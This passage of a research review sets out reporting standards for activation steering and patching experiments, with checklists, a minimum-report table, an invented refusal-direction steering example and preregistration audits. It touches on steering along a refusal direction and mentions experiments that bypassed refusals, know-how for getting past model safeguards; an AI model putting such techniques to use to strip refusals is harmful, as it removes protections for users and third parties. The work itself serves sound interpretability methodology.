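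Kadu and colleagues wrote six recommendations for activation patching. They ask experimenters to record the activations that each intervention produces, to use the same range of strengths when comparing two designs, and to state which choices they made before seeing the data. If an effect is too small to distinguish from numerical noise, the experimenter should report the comparison as unresolved. None of the recommendations covers whether the model's output stays coherent, probably because patching studies usually score only the next token.

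The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a seven-item checklist for wording conclusions. Authors using it state what they measured, what kind of evidence their method gives, what kind their claim needs and whether the two match. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tested and the cases to which the claim applies. For example, steering along an honesty direction supports a claim about control but not one about how the model represents honesty.

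Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number its assumptions. They also ask authors to test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Neither paper's list requires authors to state a dose.

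Both papers audited earlier work, but neither audit is strong evidence of how common the problems are. Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Language models did the labelling, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% across seven of them. The instructions also conflict, since the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, while the audit's codebook puts "encodes" in the strongest category. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on its causal assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. A single coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section.

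In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks authors to report which inputs and interventions they sampled, which score they averaged, and an interval that remains valid if they check the results repeatedly and stop early. Asiaee also asks them to disclose any adaptive sampling and correct for testing many components. The choice of interventions is partly a choice of dose. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a compressed version while swapping in activations from other images. The two agreed in 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. The method gives a reliable estimate of a chosen quantity, but it can't show that the quantity reveals the model's mechanism.

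*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* adds four rules for steering: choose layers and doses on separate data, scale doses to activation length, include control directions, and report intervals and comparisons with chance.

There is little sign that other groups have adopted these checklists. Kadu and colleagues cite Joshi and colleagues, Lin and Liu, and Asiaee, but a citation doesn't show that anyone has used the checklists. The checklists all date from 2026, so other groups have had little time to try them.

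### A minimum report

The table combines these lists with what is needed to plot a dose-response curve. An item is "common" if several independent groups already do it, "proposed" if at least one published list or protocol calls for it, and "synthesis" if none of the lists includes it in that form.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, numerical precision and prompt format | Any of these can change the response | Common |
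| Layer, component and dosed tokens | The same vector can act differently elsewhere | Common |
| Direction, its construction and its length | A coefficient means little without the vector's length | Proposed |
| Raw and relative dose, with the spread of activation lengths | Other researchers can convert the dose to their own units | Relative dose common, the rest synthesis |
| Every dose tested, including failures | A selected dose can hide a reversal or collapse | Full sweep proposed, failures synthesis |
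| Readout and its error rate against human labels | Scoring errors can move the midpoint | Readout common, error rate synthesis |
| Coherence rule and share of coherent replies at each dose | Broken text can look like a strong or weak response | Rule proposed, shares synthesis |
| Matched random directions | Any large disturbance might produce the effect | Common |
| Off-target measures at several doses | Side effects have their own curves | Measures common, several doses synthesis |
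| Intervals that reflect variation between prompts | Another set of prompts would give another curve | Common |
| Claim, remaining alternatives and choices made in advance | Readers can separate a test from an exploration | Proposed |
| Prompts, direction, code and scored replies | Others can refit the curve or change the scoring | Code common, replies synthesis |

The calculated relative dose can nearly double depending on which tokens are used to average activation length. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, activations in a small Qwen model averaged 1,577 in length over prompt tokens and about 840 over generated tokens. A coefficient of 1,000 is therefore a relative dose of 0.63 by the first average and 1.19 by the second. The experimenters also added three features at once, each with a coefficient of −500, and the combined vector had a length of 955. Reporting only the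 coefficient would understate that dose by almost half.

Reporting a single layer and dose can make models look more different than they are. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested steering in five Qwen3 models. At one hand-picked setting, the shares of concepts that passed, from the smallest model to the largest, were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When the researchers chose the setting for each model on held-out concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, though the two analyses also differed in other ways. The paper also describes an apparent increase in steerability with model size as a measurement artefact. In the corrected data, the effect still rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a real increase remains possible.

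Coherence tests and judges also need checking. In some settings of the *Steering grids* experiments, a standard detector of loops and abnormal lengths found no broken replies, even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Luo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.562 between an automatic judge and human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they used the judge's scores only descriptively.

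### A completed example

The following report describes an invented experiment with the refusal direction from the first section.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model | 8-billion-parameter chat model, fixed revision, 16-bit precision, standard chat format |
| Site and tokens | Residual stream after layer 14 of 32, all prompt and generated tokens |
| Direction | Difference of averages over 128 pairs of refused and answered requests, scaled to length 1 |
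| Dose | Coefficients 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Median activation length 20, with 90% of tokens between 17 and 26. Relative doses 0.05 to 1.6 |
| Full grid | Coherent refusals among all 200 prompts: 10%, 15%, 26%, 50%, 74%, 85% and 36%. Negative doses not tested |
| Readout | Judge model. On 200 human-labelled replies, it detected 94% of refusals and wrongly flagged 3% of other replies |
| Coherence | Rating of at least 50 out of 100. At least 97% of replies passed up to dose 16, and 40% at dose 32. The fit excludes doses below 90% |
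| Controls | 20 random directions of length 1 at doses 4, 8 and 16. Refusals changed by −4 to +5 points |
| Off-target | Accuracy on 1,000 mathematics questions fell by 0.6, 2.3, 8.3 and 23.4 points at doses 2, 4, 8 and 16. Refusal of harmless requests not measured |
| Interval | Midpoint 4.0, 95% interval 3.4 to 4.7 (resampled prompts) |
| Claim | The direction can cause refusal in ordinary chat. No claim about how the model normally refuses. Doses and coherence rule fixed after a pilot on other prompts |
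| Release | Prompts, direction, code and all scored replies |

Another laboratory could use this report to choose a starting dose. If its model has activations of length 100, a coefficient of 20 gives the same relative dose as the midpoint here. Readers can also use the judge's error rates to correct the measured refusal rates. A measured rate of 50% implies a true rate of about 52%, and 10% implies about 8%, so scoring errors barely affect this curve.

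The report also exposes the experiment's main weakness. Without a test on harmless requests, the direction might simply make the model refuse everything.

### What preregistration adds

In a preregistration, researchers write down their predictions and decision rules before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick the dose range or coherence rule that gives the result they prefer. Preregistration works only if they then run the tests they registered.

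The registrations for Pinto's own project contained 299 decision rules, each naming its possible outcomes, such as a prediction succeeding or failing. He searched the analysis code for anything that could produce each outcome. In finished studies, 12 outcomes had no such code. Eight of these had an explanation, such as a later stage that never ran. The other four belonged to two rules whose code could produce neither possible outcome, so those tests could not have recorded either success or failure.

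A rule that could record only success would be worse, because it would look like a real test. Here both outcomes were missing, so nobody had written the test. Pinto then wrote the missing code and both predictions succeeded, but they don't count as blind tests because he had already seen the data.

The search could show that an outcome's name appeared in the code, but not that the program would ever reach that line. It also had to skip outcomes named with ordinary words such as "pass". An early version was so permissive that it matched all 40 outcomes then known to be missing. Pinto tightened the search and confirmed that it could find 170 outcomes the code had produced.

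Two other departures from the registrations matter more for his results. One rule required steering in chat to change the response by at least 25 points and to beat random directions, but the code checked only for the 25-point change. Two registrations also required dropping the highest doses, but the main analysis kept them. Dropping them makes the interval for Llama's midpoint shift include zero. Readers can check this because the registrations are public.

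An autonomous AI system wrote the registrations, built the analysis tools and scored the outcomes, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. When one system writes both the analysis and its checks, both can contain the same mistake. One automatic check of a figure caption read the wrong file, and so did the test of that check. A separate adversarial review found the error.

Pinto withheld the text of the replies because some came from experiments that bypassed refusals. Readers can refit his main curves exactly from the released scores, but without the text they cannot rescore the replies with another judge or coherence rule.

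### The cost of a full sweep

The invented experiment needs 1,400 replies for the refusal curve, 12,000 for the random controls and 5,000 for the mathematics test. The controls account for about two-thirds of the total, but testing each random direction on 50 prompts instead of 200 would save 9,000 replies. The margin of error for each direction's refusal rate would grow from about 4 percentage points to about 8, which is still small compared with the 40-point effect at the midpoint.

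A coarse first sweep can also reduce the number of replies needed for the main curve. Doubling the relative dose from 0.05 to 1.6 takes six doses, or 180 replies with 30 prompts. Any usable range within those limits that spans more than a factor of two will contain at least one of these doses, but a narrower range could fall between them. Seven further doses around the midpoint and plateaus, each tested on 200 new prompts, bring the total to 1,580 replies. Using new prompts prevents a lucky pilot result from carrying over into the final estimate. A uniform sweep of the same range in 25% steps would need 17 doses and 3,400 replies.

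Coarse grids can make results harder to compare. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used a coarser grid for its largest models, and 38% of concepts passed in the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't compare this with the 75% in the 14-billion-parameter model, because the pass rate depends on the grid.

Stopping early can also reduce the number of samples needed. Asiaee needed 102 samples to establish that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 recovered at least 90% of the original behaviour, compared with 1,875 using a more conservative interval. Both intervals allow repeated checking, but the less conservative one narrows faster when scores vary little, as they did for this circuit. The reduction would probably be much smaller near the midpoint of a refusal curve, where yes-or-no results vary most.

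### The case against a fixed standard

Researchers still disagree about the unit of dose. In 2026, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* used standard deviations, Luo and colleagues matched KL divergence, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used a share of activation length, and *Steering grids* used raw coefficients. In Pinto's test, dividing by activation length did not make models comparable. Requiring one of these units now could entrench a poor choice.

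Experiments need not all use the same unit, but they should report the numbers needed for conversion. If a paper gives the coefficient, the vector's length, the activation lengths and the spread of activations along the direction, readers can convert the dose into most of the units in use, including a relative dose or a dose in standard deviations. Converting to a KL limit also requires the model's output probabilities. Lin and Liu make a similar argument from econometrics, where researchers routinely state their causal assumptions even though the field still argues about methods.

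Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors could fill a required section with boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and tests rather than a completed form. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploratory work or make publication harder. Researchers running a small study could address both concerns by writing "not measured" where they have no data, as in the invented report's entry for harmless requests.

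Requiring fixed cut-offs is harder to defend than requiring disclosures. Liu's repetition threshold fails on long texts and on Chinese, so if every paper had to use it, the numbers would look comparable but measure different things in different languages.
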